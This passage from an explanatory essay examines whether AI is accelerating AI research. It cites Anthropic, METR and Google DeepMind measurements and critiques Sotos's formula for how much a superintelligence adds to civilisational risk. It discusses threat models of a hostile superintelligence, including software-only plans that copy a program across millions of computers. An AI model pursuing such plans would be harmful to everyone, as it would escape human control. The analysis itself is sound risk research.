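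The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Progress continued despite the fall in productivity because research effort grew fast enough to make up for it. Companies took decades to train and hire the extra researchers, whereas a developer can copy an AI researcher as soon as there is enough computing power to run the copy. The question is therefore whether better AI adds to research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, which can't be determined from falling research productivity alone.

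Naam (2026) estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. As a simplified example, suppose people make an AI system 10 percent better, and the loop is a fifth as strong as it needs to be. The better system then produces a further gain of 2 percentage points, which leads to another 0.4 points, and so on, for a total gain of 12.5 percent. AI has increased the gain from people's work by a quarter, but progress would stop if people stopped contributing.

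Naam expects very rapid progress anyway, and he admits he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He published the estimate in September 2026, a few weeks before much better evidence about one company came out.

### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both reported on this in the autumn of 2026, and their results differ. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how far Claude has automated the company's AI research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

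In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. AI at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous. Claude models rated Claude's role, so the ratings may be biased in its favour.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't show how much faster research goes. Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of an explosion, argues that handing over tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. As a precedent, he cites software teams, many of which now have AI write nearly all their code but have sped up only moderately.

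A company's total output of code can also mislead. A commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but that the team finds good ones about as often as before. The extra code for failed ideas helps rule them out, but a company that measures its progress by lines of code will overestimate it.

METR therefore tried to measure the pace of progress itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

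If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the increase. But the estimated doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80 percent, it would add only 0.08 if the true speed-up is 1.1, and about 0.3 if it is 1.4.

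Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Google DeepMind said its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One Gemini 4 model scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told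 an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The two companies may use AI differently, and they measured progress with different indexes. AI can also make a major contribution without speeding up progress if it only offsets the growing difficulty of research. Suppose the next improvement is 30 percent harder to find than the last one, and AI makes researchers 30 percent more productive. The index would rise at the same rate as before, but without AI its rise would have slowed. If this happened at Google DeepMind, a steady pace is compatible with both the report and Kavukcuoglu's remark.

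Anthropic's figures are the best evidence so far that AI can do more than offset the difficulty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns had yet appeared that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) This evidence weakens Naam's case, which relied partly on the absence of any sign of acceleration. It doesn't refute his estimate, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace for a while, especially when people and computing power also keep increasing.

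Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier pace, with AI plausibly the cause. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

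Nobody has measured whether the acceleration will compound. One doubling of the pace doesn't establish that another will follow, or that it will take less time. The evidence does weaken Good's assumption that the process begins with a machine far more capable than any human. Anthropic's research seems to have sped up with models that still needed people to supervise all their work, so AI may start improving AI well before anyone builds an engineering superintelligence.

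### People with a narrow system

An engineering superintelligence could also have large effects without improving itself, if people provided the abilities it lacked. Sotos makes a strong version of this claim about threats to civilisation. He describes people supplying the intention and planning while "savant software", his term for narrow superhuman systems, supplies the skill. He argues that this combination could already cause, or soon will be able to cause, almost any disaster that a superintelligence could cause with the same equipment.

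The argument applies to good uses as well. A city that wants a tram network can choose the routes, raise the money and negotiate with residents itself, and it could leave the tracks, vehicles and power supply to an engineering system. A general superintelligence might plan better routes and persuade more residents, but the city would get much of the benefit without one. A general superintelligence would make a larger difference in a crisis that required thousands of good decisions within an hour, because people could not make them that quickly.

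The one exception in Sotos's chart of threats is "new inventions", which it lists only under a malevolent superintelligence, as if people with narrow systems could not produce them. An engineering superintelligence would be a narrow system that could produce them, so his argument would extend to inventions as long as people could build them and understood what they were for.

Sotos also tries to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add. He imagines N people who are able to end civilisation, each with the same small probability P of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the median time that civilisation survives is approximately

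median survival in years = 0.693 / (N × P)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With 3,000 such people and a probability of one in a million each, the median is 231 years. A superintelligence that was exactly as dangerous as one of them would bring the total to 3,001 and shorten the median by only 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years and one more actor shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence might matter no more than one extra biologist.

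Much of this depends on treating the actors as equally dangerous. Sotos handles unequal ones by counting an actor with three times the usual probability as three people. A superintelligence 100 times as dangerous as a person would then count as 100 people and shorten the median from 231 years to about 224. But he also considers one with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, which counts as about 50,000 people. Adding these to the original 3,000 would cut the median to about 13 years. Sotos replies that 50,000 people with this ability are a more likely and nearer prospect than such a machine, but that is an empirical claim his formula can't support.

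The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose the 3,000 people would act only in response to the same rare event, such as a particular kind of war, so in any year either all of them act or none does. The yearly risk is then one in a million instead of about 3,000 in a million, and the median is about 693,000 years. Adding an independent superintelligence with the same one-in-a-million probability would double the risk and halve the median. Real people share some motives and respond to some of the same events, so they are between full independence and always acting together. A superintelligence could therefore shorten the median by much more than Sotos's 28 days.

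His formula also counts a superintelligence as one actor, though its owner could run thousands of copies. Copies of the same model would probably behave alike, so they would add less risk than thousands of independent people. But they could do far more work than one person, which would make each attempt more likely to succeed.

Narrow systems would change the calculation by giving more people the ability to do harm. If an engineering system raised the number of capable people from 3,000 to 30,000, the median would fall from 231 years to 23, even if the system had no goals. This supports Sotos's view that narrow systems deserve attention now, whatever the danger from a general superintelligence.

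On the other hand, the formula has no term for defence. The same engineering system could design better air filters, faster sensors for new diseases and safer laboratory equipment, which would lower each attacker's chance of success. A tenfold reduction in that chance would cancel a tenfold increase in the number of capable people. But defenders would have to build and install the equipment in millions of buildings, while an attacker might need only one laboratory.

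Sotos thinks the time needed to make physical things can protect people. If a hostile superintelligence's plan needed a transmitter every 1,000 feet across the world, even it could not build them instantly, and people would have time to respond. This protection is weakest against plans that need only software, because copies of a program can reach millions of computers within hours.
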